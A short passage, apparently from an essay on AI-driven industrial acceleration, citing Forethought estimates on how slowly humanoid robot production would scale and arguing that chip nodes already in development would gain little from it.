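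The robots would also arrive too late to help some nodes. Forethought estimates that producing millions of humanoid robots would take years after someone had developed a perfect one, and that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. A node already in development when AI became superhuman would probably reach volume production with much the same tools it started with.
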